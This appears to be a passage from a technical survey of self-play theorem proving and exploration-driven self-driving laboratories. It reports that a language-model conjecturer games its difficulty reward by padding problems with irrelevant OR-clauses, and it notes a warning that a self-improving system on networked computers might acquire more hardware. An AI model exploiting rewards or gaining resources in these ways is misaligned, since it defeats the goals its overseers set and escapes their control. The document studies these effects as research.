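These conditions let in worthless tasks. At first, copying an input to the output would qualify. So would memorizing an arbitrary table one entry at a time, because the solver can't give an answer it hasn't stored. Schmidhuber argues that the algorithm can't go on like this forever, using a fresh part of the solver for each task, because storage runs out. A solver with room for 1,000 bits can hold about 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no answers. After that, it can take on more only by finding shorter code for what it already does. He expects many kinds of solver to start reusing code much earlier, since a solution that borrows existing code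 is often quicker to find. In *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012), a neural network frequently reused code from skills it had invented before.

The storage limit is a weak safeguard for a research machine. A bigger solver has room for more tables, and Schmidhuber warns against running a general version on networked computers, where it might acquire more hardware. The search is also greedy, so a long series of easy tasks can delay the hard ones. The self-made skills don't have to be useful for anything else, and Schmidhuber notes that people can always design outside tasks on which these skills don't help or even slow the solver down. He suggests inserting human goals at regular intervals to steer the system in a useful direction.

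### Starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, an agent that receives the axioms of one branch of mathematics and no human theorems, proofs or text. They tried it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. A single language model with random starting weights both proposes conjectures and tries to prove them.

An untrained network would normally write gibberish, so Minimo allows it only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Most of the early conjectures are still false or too hard to prove. When the prover finds a proof, the agent estimates its difficulty from how unlikely the prover was to choose those steps, and counts the least likely tenth of proofs as hard. The conjecturer trains on statements labelled with their difficulty, so it can then generate hard ones when given that label.

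The prover succeeds on only about 10 to 20% of each batch of conjectures, which gives the agent little to learn from, so Minimo also trains on failed proof attempts. For example, while trying to prove that 2 + 1 = 0, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, and it then trains as though that had been the goal. Without this step, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy statements.

Each agent went through five rounds of 200 conjectures. Proofs of the agent's own conjectures grew longer in all three fields, as the table shows.

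| Field | Average steps, early | Average steps, late | Longest proof, early | Longest proof, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

The agents also got better at proving theorems chosen by people and absent from the training data. These were 35 laws of logic from a textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Only the final arithmetic agent could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable. The test is small, but it shows that practice on self-made problems can help agents solve problems that people find worth stating.

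The conjectures themselves got longer without getting deeper. In group theory, where e stands for the identity element, the agent began with statements such as e = e. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that, for every g,

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Both sides equal e because multiplying by e changes nothing, but the proof takes nine steps. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the agent's fixed library. Minimo can't define a new concept or use a proved theorem as a lemma, so the easiest way to make a statement harder is to make it longer. Human mathematicians can state deep results briefly because they build on earlier definitions and theorems.

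### Barely provable statements

The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025, starts from pretrained language models instead of random weights. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes STP's conjecturer as taking a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and returning a related theorem. Training pushes the conjecturer towards statements that the current prover can only just prove. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the prover works on the original training theorems and the new conjectures. It uses expert iteration, which alternates between generating proofs and learning from the successful ones.

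A statement can be barely provable because it is convoluted. STP therefore needed "elegance filters", rules of thumb that discard artificially complicated conjectures. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) doubt that such rules fully capture elegance or relevance. They also note that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting theorems were varied.

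Dong and Ma later helped to test STP against a newer method in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The test used the same 3,323 Lean problems for both methods. The newer method overtook STP after the models had produced about a million outputs, and it stayed ahead. The test may have been somewhat unfavourable to STP, because the researchers had already removed every problem that the published STP prover solved more than half the time.

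### Code puzzles with a computer as judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, apply self-play to programming, with one language model as both proposer and solver. Every task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. Suppose a program doubles the numbers in a list and adds them up, so that it turns [1, 2, 3] into 12. The three kinds of task are:

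- **Deduction:** given the program and [1, 2, 3], predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and 12, find an input that works, such as [6].
- **Induction:** given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

For deduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the correct output. Python also checks the solver's answers, so no human has to write questions or grade answers. To encourage variety, the system shows the proposer some of its earlier tasks and tells it to write different ones.

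The solver tries each task n times. If p̂ is the share of correct answers, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if p̂ is 0 or 1, and r = 1 − p̂ otherwise.

The best possible result for the proposer is thus a task that the solver gets right exactly once. But a very hard task will usually produce no correct answers at all and earn nothing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is

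(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. With two attempts this equals p(1 − p), the learnability score used to select environments. With eight attempts the average reward is highest when p is about 0.26, and with 64 when p is about 0.06, so a proposer that gets more attempts per task should favour harder tasks. Like p(1 − p), this reward takes no account of what the task is about.

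Even so, the practice helped with problems the model had not set itself. On standard benchmarks, the coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points for a general 7-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 for the coding version, though both had practised only on code. The method also beat earlier models trained on human-selected problems, by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding.

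The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to this last stage of training. The Qwen models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, which affected the outcome. In mathematics, the coding model began 3.6 points behind the general one and finished 0.7 points ahead after the same kind of self-play. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong coding ability amplifies the gains from self-play, and the coding model acquired that ability in pretraining.

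### New abilities or more reliable answers

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, examined whether Absolute Zero teaches a model to solve new problems. They had the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coding models answer each question many times, before and after self-play, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up with many attempts and did slightly better, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

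For example, suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and training raises that to 50%. That is a large gain on a single attempt, but given 100 attempts, the original model already had a 99.4% chance of solving the problem at least once. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly made the models better at finding answers they could already produce. They also argue theoretically that self-play can't teach a model a solution if the model originally gave it zero probability. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too unlikely to turn up during training.

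The models' outputs also became less varied during training. This happened more slowly when the researchers stopped training the proposer, perhaps because the model was then adapting to only one role.

A different reward for difficulty did not help. R-Zero, another 2025 system that starts without any supplied questions, pays its proposer most when the solver is right half the time. Chae and colleagues put a reward of this kind into Absolute Zero,

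r = 1 − 2|p̂ − 0.5|,

again with zero for tasks that the solver always or never gets right. Final accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero owes its success to other parts of the system.

Bailey and colleagues say that self-play methods for language models generally stop improving over long runs. Most of these methods, including R-Zero and Absolute Zero, reward the proposer based only on how often the solver succeeds. Bailey and colleagues argue that the proposer learns to exploit this reward with needlessly complex problems. Their evidence comes from long runs in theorem proving. Neither they nor Chae and colleagues ran R-Zero itself, so its plateau is less well documented than the general pattern.

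### A Guide for the conjecturer

Bailey and colleagues wanted the prover to solve 3,323 Lean problems. Most came from a collection of human-written problems, from grade school to undergraduate level, and software had translated them into Lean. The researchers filtered out easy problems and those that seemed false.

In each round, the conjecturer reads every unsolved target and writes a simpler, related problem for it. The prover makes eight attempts at each target and each invented problem. A third role, the Guide, then rates the invented problems. All three roles start from the same model, which has 7 billion parameters. The Guide's score is

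relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy).

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the problem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the Guide's score zero. The conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the prover's failure rate, but it is zero if the prover never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For example, a clean problem with a relevance of 4 gets a Guide score of 7, and if the prover solves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A problem that jumbles together unrelated alternatives gets no reward, even if its difficulty suits the prover.

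Bailey and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the prover practises only on the targets. To estimate how many targets each method would eventually solve, they fitted the curve

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)ᴮ).

Here R(C) is the share of targets solved after the model has produced C outputs, R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, and C₀ and B set when and how quickly the curve rises. The full method's fitted ceiling was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's, and the method passed that lower ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds.

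After 200 rounds, the small prover had solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter prover of the same family did with four attempts at each. It had practised on those same targets throughout, so this doesn't show that it is the better prover in general. The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores zero on these by definition, and it ran for only half as long. But the full method did beat repeated sampling from the original model, which suggests that the limit Chae and colleagues found doesn't hold for all self-play.

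The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Conjecturer sees targets | Conjecturer learns | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen conjecturer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| No targets and no Guide | No | Yes | No | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

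The version with neither targets nor Guide comes closest to a research drive without human goals. Its conjecturer wrote many problems of suitable difficulty, but practising on them didn't help the prover solve any more targets. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from showing the conjecturer the targets, and adding the Guide brought a smaller gain.

The frozen conjecturer failed because the prover soon mastered the kinds of problems it could write and had less and less to practise on, not because the problems became strange.

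### How the problems degenerated

Without the Guide, the conjecturer eventually filled its problems with OR-clauses. The share of invented problems with a conclusion of the form "A or B" rose to over 80% (near 100% according to one passage of the paper), compared with fewer than 10% of the human targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

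OR-clauses probably offer an easy way to adjust difficulty. "A or B or C" is true if any one part is true, so a conjecturer can add irrelevant alternatives to a provable statement. The result is still provable, but the prover has to work out which part to prove. Lean checks the proofs of these self-generated puzzles and accepts only correct ones.

After about four million outputs, the conjecturer without a Guide began to produce far more solvable problems than the one with a Guide. The prover therefore had more material but solved fewer targets, so the number of conjectured problems it solved was a misleading measure of progress.

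The evidence that the Guide improves the final result is weaker than the evidence that it keeps the problems tidy. The fitted ceilings differ by 1.6 points. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of the data, its ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. If both ceilings are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is also about 1.6 points. However, the Guide version led at every stage of the actual runs, a comparison that doesn't depend on the fitted curves.

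For the last 300 targets that the full method solved, more of the problems invented for each target became suitable for training as the prover got closer to solving it. Bailey and colleagues point out that one would expect this if the invented problems were useful stepping stones. It could also happen if the prover was just getting better at that kind of mathematics.

People played a large part in defining a good problem. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long test run, looked for flaws and instructed the Guide to give such problems lower scores. The final instructions include an explicit penalty for conclusions with several unrelated OR-clauses. The scarcity of OR-clauses under the Guide therefore shows that the penalty works, but it is little evidence that a language model can recognise worthwhile mathematics without being told what to avoid. They also fine-tuned the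 Guide on 2,048 examples from another model so that it would answer in the right format. They expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise which invented problems lead quickly to solved targets.

The conjecturer's learning also depends on how the prover is trained. One popular training method made the prover's answers almost identical from one attempt to the next. The prover then solved most problems either every time or never, and the conjecturer gets no reward in either case. The conjecturer stopped learning, and self-play did no better than that training method alone. The full method avoids this by training the prover only on correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time.

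### Using human documents

Some systems base their problems on existing documents instead of unsolved targets. Bailey and colleagues cite several that use real data, including SPICE, which draws on a corpus of texts. LeanConjecturer, from Onda and colleagues, gives OpenAI's o3 model a file from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and prompts it to write as many similar but not identical theorems as possible. Conjectures that pass its checks become the source material for the next round.

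Starting from 40 files, the system wrote 12,289 statements. Of these, 10,950 were well formed and 4,130 were not already in Mathlib. An automatic proof tool could not prove 3,776 of those 4,130. For 25 of the 40 files, the system was still finding new statements when it reached the limit of 15 rounds.

These figures are weak evidence of importance. The prompt was for "slight variations", and the proof tool can fail to prove a statement because it is false. From one file containing a single theorem, the system generated 412 statements, of which 108 were well formed and not proved by the tool. A stronger prover did verify some of the system's non-trivial theorems in topology. Onda and colleagues also used conjectures from one topology file to train a prover in that area, and report that it improved. They did not compare their conjectures with ones written without documents, so the best evidence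 that human material helps is still the comparison with and without targets.

### A graph of theorems

Chen and Li analyse mathematically when self-play can keep expanding. They treat theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems if every prover of a given type has nearly the same success rate on both. The conjecturer moves at random from a known theorem to a neighbour. Because success rates differ little between neighbours, the prover has a reasonable chance of proving the new theorem. It then trains on the proofs it finds, and the conjecturer takes another step.

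How fast this spreads depends on how many lines lead out of the territory already covered. In the simplest case, let A be any finite set of theorems, deg(A) the number of line ends at its members, and |∂A| the number of lines that leave the set. Chen and Li require a constant κ such that

deg(A) ≤ κ |∂A|

for every such set. They prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove then grows exponentially. Their lower bound on that number rises in each round by a factor of

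[(1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²))]²,

where ε is the share of the training theorems that the prover fails to learn. If κ is 2, at least half the line ends in any set lead outside it. With ε at 0.05, the factor is about 1.18, so the lower bound doubles roughly every four rounds. The condition fails for a single long chain of theorems, because a stretch of the chain never has more than two exits.

Exponential growth doesn't guarantee breadth. Suppose arithmetic is one endlessly branching tree of theorems, geometry is another, and a single line connects them. The condition still holds, but a conjecturer that starts in arithmetic may almost never reach geometry, even as the prover masters an exponentially growing number of arithmetic theorems. Chen and Li mention that a prover's knowledge can grow through increasingly complex arithmetic problems without becoming more fundamental.

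They therefore propose to measure diversity by counting all theorems within τ steps of one that the prover can prove. Six proved theorems in one cluster bring only that cluster within reach, while six spread over two clusters bring both. To get a score that a conjecturer can optimise, they imagine a random walk of τ steps from each training theorem. If P(x) is the probability of ending at theorem x, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long walk would spend there, the diversity of the training set is

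Div = 1 / Σ [P(x)² / π(x)].

If all theorems have the same π, Div is 0.1 when the walks' endpoints are spread evenly over a tenth of the graph, and 1 when they are spread evenly over the whole graph.

Their improved conjecturer looks τ steps ahead and prefers neighbours that lead to different regions. This makes the most difference when the graph consists of dense clusters with few links between them. In an idealised graph with 100 theorems per cluster and links from each theorem to three other clusters, a random conjecturer leaves its cluster in about 3% of steps, and the improved one in about 75%.

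The result is theoretical so far, and it addresses repetition more directly than triviality. A hundred unrelated arbitrary tables would form a hundred separate clusters, and a conjecturer that visited them all would score well on diversity. The lines in the graph also show only which theorems are similarly hard for a prover, so a theorem gets no credit for helping to prove many others. Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer works from one theorem at a time, so it can't naturally combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to propose that X implies Z.

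## Exploration and optimisation in self-driving laboratories

A proof checker can test a conjecture at almost no cost, but a chemistry experiment uses up materials and instrument time, and some measurements damage the sample. A self-driving laboratory lets an algorithm choose each experiment and a robot carry it out. Most of these laboratories optimise, which means that they look for the recipe with the highest value of some property. Their usual method is Bayesian optimisation, which repeats four steps:

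1. A surrogate model, fitted to the results so far, gives every candidate experiment a predicted value and an uncertainty.
2. An acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score, and the algorithm picks the candidate with the highest score.
3. The robot runs that experiment.
4. The model updates its predictions with the result.

The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which represents a range of curves or surfaces that could fit the data. Their spread measures the uncertainty, which is low near recipes the robot has already tried and high elsewhere.

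### One choice under several rules

In an invented example, the best result so far is 8 and the robot can try one of three recipes. The model's prediction for each recipe's result is a normal distribution.

| Candidate | Predicted value | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 8 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.20 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 16% | 0.25 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |

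A rule that chooses the highest predicted value picks A. Pure exploration, which chooses the candidate with the most uncertain prediction, picks B. Choosing the candidate most likely to beat 8 also picks A, although A would probably beat it by very little. *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery* (2026) warns that this last rule can get stuck on a local optimum, a recipe better than similar ones but not the best overall, because it ignores the size of the possible gain.

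Expected improvement takes the size into account. Let b be the best result so far, and let the candidate's value be Y = μ + σZ, where μ is the prediction, σ the standard deviation and Z a standard normal variable. The improvement is Y − b if that is positive, and otherwise zero because the laboratory keeps its old recipe. With z = (μ − b)/σ, the improvement is positive when Z > −z. Averaging it gives

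EI = ∫ (μ − b + σt) φ(t) dt, from t = −z to infinity,

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. The constant part contributes (μ − b) times the probability that Z exceeds −z, which equals Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. For the other part, the integral of tφ(t) is −φ(t), so it contributes σφ(z). Therefore

EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z).

For C, z is −0.5, and the formula gives −1 × 0.309 + 2 × 0.352 ≈ 0.40. This is also the value of information for a laboratory that will run one additional, accurate experiment and then use the best recipe it has measured.

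If C turns out to be worth 9 and the other predictions stay the same, B's expected improvement falls to 0.13 and A's to 0.004. The algorithm then picks B, the candidate whose predicted value is most uncertain. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the safer candidate, A, now has almost no expected improvement.

The damaged six-legged robot described earlier used another common rule, which scores each candidate by μ + κσ. In this example, the rule picks A if κ is below 2/3, C if κ is between 2/3 and 2, and B if κ is above 2. Whoever sets κ therefore decides how much the laboratory explores. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) recommends choosing the acquisition function to suit the campaign's goal. Its options include the knowledge gradient, which measures how much an experiment is expected to raise the model's highest predicted value for any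 recipe, so a recipe can score well because of what testing it would reveal about others.

### How much faster than chance

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how many experiments these methods save. If F(y) is the share of recipes with a value of at most y, the typical best result y after n random experiments satisfies

F(y)ⁿ = 1/2.

Ten random experiments have an even chance of finding a recipe in the top 6.7%, and an even chance of reaching the top 1% takes about 69 experiments. The median speed-up in the published comparisons was sixfold, which would cut those 69 experiments to about 12. The improvement in quality over the reference method was largest at 10 to 20 experiments for each variable the robot could adjust.

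These figures deserve some caution. Only 40% of the 111 studies in the initial search tried to measure the benefit. Most comparisons replayed old data instead of running two sets of new experiments, and the usual baseline was random choice instead of an experienced chemist. The speed-up also measures progress towards a chosen property, so it can't show whether a laboratory that explores without a target has learned anything important.

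### The curious droplet robot

In *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (2020), Grizou, Points and colleagues gave a chemistry robot no property to maximise. The robot mixed four oils, placed four droplets of the mixture on a soapy solution in a dish, and filmed them for 90 seconds. Such droplets can move, divide and merge, which makes them a simple model of early cells. Software measured the average speed and number of droplets.

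Before each experiment, the algorithm picked a random target, such as a high speed and many droplets. It used all earlier results to estimate which mixture would come closest, and the robot tried that mixture. Many targets were physically impossible, but aiming for them led the robot to unusual mixtures. The comparison robot chose mixtures at random. Each method was run three times at each of two temperatures, with 1,000 experiments per run.

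At 27°C, the curious robot covered 73.4% of the range of behaviour the researchers measured, compared with 22.5% for random choice. It found more variety in its first 128 experiments than random choice did in 1,000. The next table gives the average number of experiments per run in which the droplets moved faster than 3 millimetres per second.

| Room temperature | Curious robot | Random mixtures |
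|---|---|---|
| 22.6°C | 93 | 19 |
| 27.0°C | 395 | 29 |

The researchers discovered the effect of temperature by accident. In an earlier set of three runs with the curious algorithm, the third produced no droplets faster than 5 millimetres per second. They looked for changes in the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software before suspecting the room's temperature, which nobody had recorded. They then ran the comparison in the table to check whether random choice would also have revealed the effect. The increase under random choice, from 19 to 29, was not statistically significant, so they concluded that the discovery depended on the curious algorithm. That conclusion may be too strong, because there were only three runs per condition and more runs might have made the smaller difference detectable. But the curious algorithm did make the effect much easier to see.

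The robot didn't detect the anomaly or investigate its cause. It couldn't adjust the temperature and didn't measure it. People explained the anomaly by tracking how fast each oil dissolved. They traced an early burst of movement mainly to one oil, pentanol, and a later, smoother one to the breakdown of another, diethyl phthalate.

### Molecules outside the trend

Random targets have to come from somewhere, and Grizou and colleagues drew them from a fixed range of speeds and droplet counts. Terayama, Sumita and colleagues (2020), in *Pushing property limits in materials discovery via boundless objective-free exploration*, object that a search of this kind isn't designed to look beyond its range. Their method, BLOX, needs no range. It predicts the properties of every untested molecule and scores each prediction p by

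novelty = SD(V) − SD(V ∪ {p}).

V is the set of property values found so far, and SD, the Stein discrepancy, measures how far a set of points is from being evenly spread. The highest score goes to the molecule whose predicted properties would make V most even, which usually lie at the edge of V.

Terayama and colleagues applied BLOX to 100,000 commercially available molecules from a database of drug candidates. The two properties were the wavelength of light a molecule absorbs and how strongly it absorbs that light. They calculated both with quantum chemistry, which took about 30 minutes per molecule. After 200 molecules, random selection had found only molecules that absorbed fairly weakly, at wavelengths of 200 to 500 nanometres. BLOX had also found many that absorbed more strongly or at longer wavelengths.

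The researchers then tested eight unusual molecules in the laboratory. For seven, the measured absorption was close to the calculated value, but they could not record any absorption for the eighth, a sedative called paraldehyde. The seven matches show that BLOX had found real outliers rather than calculation errors, but not that the molecules are useful. Terayama and colleagues suggest solar-cell dyes and harmless ultraviolet filters as possible uses.

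How well BLOX explores depends on its surrogate model. It quickly found a wide spread of molecules with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With a neural network, it did no better than random choice at first, because the network needed more data to predict which molecules would be unusual.

Laboratory software still includes BLOX. *NIMO* (2026) recommends it for building libraries of varied materials and for finding outliers that optimisation would miss. Its predecessor, *NIMS-OS* (2023), advises users to limit the search to three or four measured properties, because exploring more takes longer. BLOX therefore works best when someone first narrows down what to measure, even though it has no objective.

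Testing a wider range of molecules doesn't always improve predictions much. In *A semi-automated material exploration scheme to predict the solubilities of tetraphenylporphyrin derivatives*, a selection rule designed to cover a large family of molecules covered 1.5 to 3.5 times as much of it as random choice did, but the resulting prediction errors ranged from 18% lower to 20% higher. Picking the molecules with the most uncertain predictions covered less of the family than random choice did.

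### Mapping first and optimising later

Unlike the previous examples, which explore for the sake of exploring, CAMEO, from *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning* (Kusne, Yu and colleagues, 2020), explores in order to optimise better. The atoms in an alloy can arrange themselves in different crystal structures, called phases, and a property often changes sharply at the boundary between phases. An ordinary surrogate model given only the composition may smooth over such a boundary, so CAMEO maps the phases first. It measures whichever sample should remove the most errors from the map, until the map has converged to 80%, a threshold the user sets. It then fits a separate model of the property within each phase and searches the most promising phase for the best material.

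Kusne and colleagues used CAMEO to search 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for one that could store data as light. Such a material switches between an ordered and a disordered state, and they wanted the mixture with the largest optical difference between the two. CAMEO found the best mixture after 19 measurements in about 10 hours, whereas measuring all 177 would have taken more than 90 hours. Its optical difference was 0.76 electronvolts, compared with 0.23 for a well-known material used in rewritable discs. The new mixture lay on a phase boundary, where CAMEO's designers expected such materials to be.

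That run was luckier than most. In 100 simulated repeats, CAMEO came within 1% of the best value in its first 20 measurements 31% of the time, compared with 10% for the best standard method, which used the μ + κσ rule. CAMEO's average lead over that method reached about 35 measurements, but 25 of those came from optical scans of all 177 samples, taken before the run. An expert also calculated the target property from those scans for each sample CAMEO selected. Mapping helped, but much of the speed came from information people had already collected.

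The preprint *On-the-fly Closed-loop Autonomous Materials Discovery via Bayesian Active Learning* (2020) reports that CAMEO at first lagged behind the standard method on an easier test problem, where the property had one broad peak, because it was still mapping phases. It overtook the standard method after switching to optimisation.

### Searching for a chosen subset

A researcher may want a particular set of materials rather than the single best one or a complete map. *Targeted materials discovery using Bayesian algorithm execution* (2023), by Chitturi, Ramdas and colleagues, describes a method for finding such a set. The user writes a short program that would pick out the wanted materials if the properties of every candidate were known. Because the true properties are unknown, the method runs this program on the surrogate model's predictions.

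One version, MeanBAX, runs the program on the average predictions and measures the most uncertain of the candidates that the program selects. If the user in the earlier example wanted values between 4 and 6, MeanBAX would pick B, the only candidate with a prediction in that range. Another version, InfoBAX, runs the program on many sets of plausible values. It then measures the candidate with the highest expected information gain about the program's output, which is the only unknown the user has chosen to include.

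Chitturi and colleagues tested these methods on existing data, starting from 20 different sets of ten initial measurements. One task was to find every way of making titanium dioxide particles of six specified sizes with little variation. Another was to find which of 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel had two magnetic properties within set ranges. On both tasks, the new methods found more of the targets than choosing at random, measuring the most uncertain candidate, or using a standard method for balancing several objectives.

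Their advantage in understanding the system was less consistent. For the particles, measuring the most uncertain candidates gave equally accurate predictions of which recipes belonged to the target set. Particle size varied smoothly with the recipe, so a general map of that relationship was enough to identify the set. The alloys were less regular, and the general map was worse at identifying the target set.

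### Surprise and novelty at the microscope

Some laboratories have adopted the signals that curious agents use in games. In *Curiosity Driven Exploration to Optimize Structure-Property Learning in Microscopy*, Vatsavai, Narasimha and colleagues (2025) studied a thin film whose electrical polarisation varies from place to place. A microscope can photograph the film quickly, but measuring how one spot responds to a voltage takes longer and may damage the sample. One neural network learned to predict this response from the image around a spot. A second network predicted the first one's error, and the microscope measured where the predicted error was largest, with a bonus for unfamiliar spots.

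The microscope took most of its measurements at boundaries between differently polarised regions, where the response was hardest to predict. Across 100 trials on existing data, its predictions improved more than they did with random sampling. Vatsavai and colleagues warned that the microscope could keep measuring spots that contain only noise.

Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues (2026), a related group, tested that danger in *Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure-Property Learning*. They added noise to about 30% of the responses in a similar dataset, all in one part of the film. They then compared four ways of choosing spots, each over 30 trials, and measured the final prediction error on clean data only.

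| How the microscope chose spots | Final error |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted error, with a filter for bad measurements | 0.0307 |
| At random | 0.0355 |
| Highest predicted error, with an extra image task | 0.0365 |
| Highest predicted error | 0.0394 |

Without a filter, curiosity led to worse predictions than choosing measurements at random, because the microscope kept returning to the noisy area. This is the noisy-TV problem in a real scientific dataset, although the researchers added the noise themselves. Their filter compares each measurement with the equation for a simple vibrating object and steers the microscope away from areas where the fit is poor. It worked well here because people already knew what a good measurement should look like. In an unfamiliar material, the same filter could reject a real effect that the equation doesn't describe.

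Another defence is to wait before reacting. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) estimates how strongly an experiment's results depend on its settings and checks whether new data change that estimate more than expected. It never responds to a single strange reading, so it needs at least one more measurement before changing course.

*BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) instead selects experiments for novelty, adapting novelty search to experiments too expensive for evolutionary methods. The algorithm draws one plausible result for each candidate from a Gaussian process and picks the candidate whose result lies farthest from earlier ones. It first smooths the earlier results so that random measurement errors don't count as new behaviour. In tests that included porous materials and drug-like molecules, BEACON found a wider range of behaviours than several competing methods with the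 same number of experiments. The user still chooses which results count and how to measure the distance between them.

Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy*, ran a version of BEACON on an electron microscope. This version reduces each spectrum to a single number, such as the strength of one element's signal, and compares new predictions only with an "elite set" of earlier results that rank highest by the user's criteria. If the elite results are 9 and 10, a predicted 2 therefore counts as more novel than a predicted 12, even if the microscope has already recorded hundreds of 2s. *PATHFINDER* (2026) describes another microscope method, INS²ANE, that adds a novelty score to an ordinary reward instead of replacing the reward.

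### When exploration is worth the samples

Exploration is most useful when nobody can say in advance what a good result would be. The droplet researchers had no reason to optimise for sensitivity to temperature, because they didn't know it existed. Exploration also suits questions about a whole system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of BATCHIE, which chooses drug combinations to test so that it can learn how the full range behaves, not just which one works best.

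A map becomes more valuable when people can reuse it. In an invented example, finding the best material for one property takes 20 measurements, whereas mapping the phases takes 60 and reduces each later search to 5. For one property, mapping first takes 65 measurements instead of 20. The two approaches take the same number for four properties, and mapping takes 90 fewer for ten. The comparison requires an estimate of how many questions people will ask later, which a laboratory can't get from its surrogate model.

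Some exploration also helps when the goal is known but the function being optimised has several peaks. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls settling for a local optimum the "exploitation trap". Chitturi and colleagues expect more exploratory methods to cope better with noisy data or a poorly fitted model, because both make the current best prediction less reliable. They recommend such methods for automated facilities that can run many experiments. For slow manual work with a small budget, they favour MeanBAX, which found more of the wanted materials early.

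Exploration wastes samples when the goal is clear and the model already predicts well, or when most of the space is irrelevant to the question. When there is a single broad peak, as in CAMEO's easier test, mapping the space before optimising has little benefit. Exploration also needs more experiments as the number of variables grows. With ten settings for each variable, three variables make 1,000 possible experiments and six make a million, so even very efficient exploration can test only a tiny share.

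### What people fixed beforehand

Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, note that standard Bayesian optimisation needs a fixed procedure, a list of adjustable parameters and at least one measurable objective. Without the objective, a system still needs the fixed procedure and the list of parameters, as the examples in this section show.

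| System | What it could vary | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet robot | Proportions of four oils | Average speed and number of droplets |
| BLOX | Choice among 100,000 purchasable molecules | Calculated wavelength and strength of absorption |
| Curious microscope | Position on a chosen film | Response to a voltage |
| Novelty-seeking electron microscope | Position on a chosen sample | One number from each X-ray spectrum |

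Each of these choices rules out some discoveries. A fifth oil might have produced new behaviour, and a molecule with an unusual colour might also have an unusual smell or toxicity that BLOX did not search for. Grizou and colleagues say they chose speed and division because these resemble the behaviour of simple living things, and acknowledge that this may have biased what the robot could find.

Language models are taking over some of the planning. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a catalysis campaign in which people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments, while an AI agent needed about one hour and ran experiments at twice the rate. In another project, GPT-5 worked with a remote laboratory over six rounds of experiments to improve protein production. In both cases, people had already decided what to improve.

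Grizou and colleagues proposed that the robot instead learn what to measure from the droplet videos. This would remove the human choice of speed and droplet count. It might also have made the temperature effect easier to detect, because the droplets' movement in a known mixture revealed the room temperature to within about a degree. But a system that learned to distinguish the two kinds of movement would have had no thermometer readings to relate them to.

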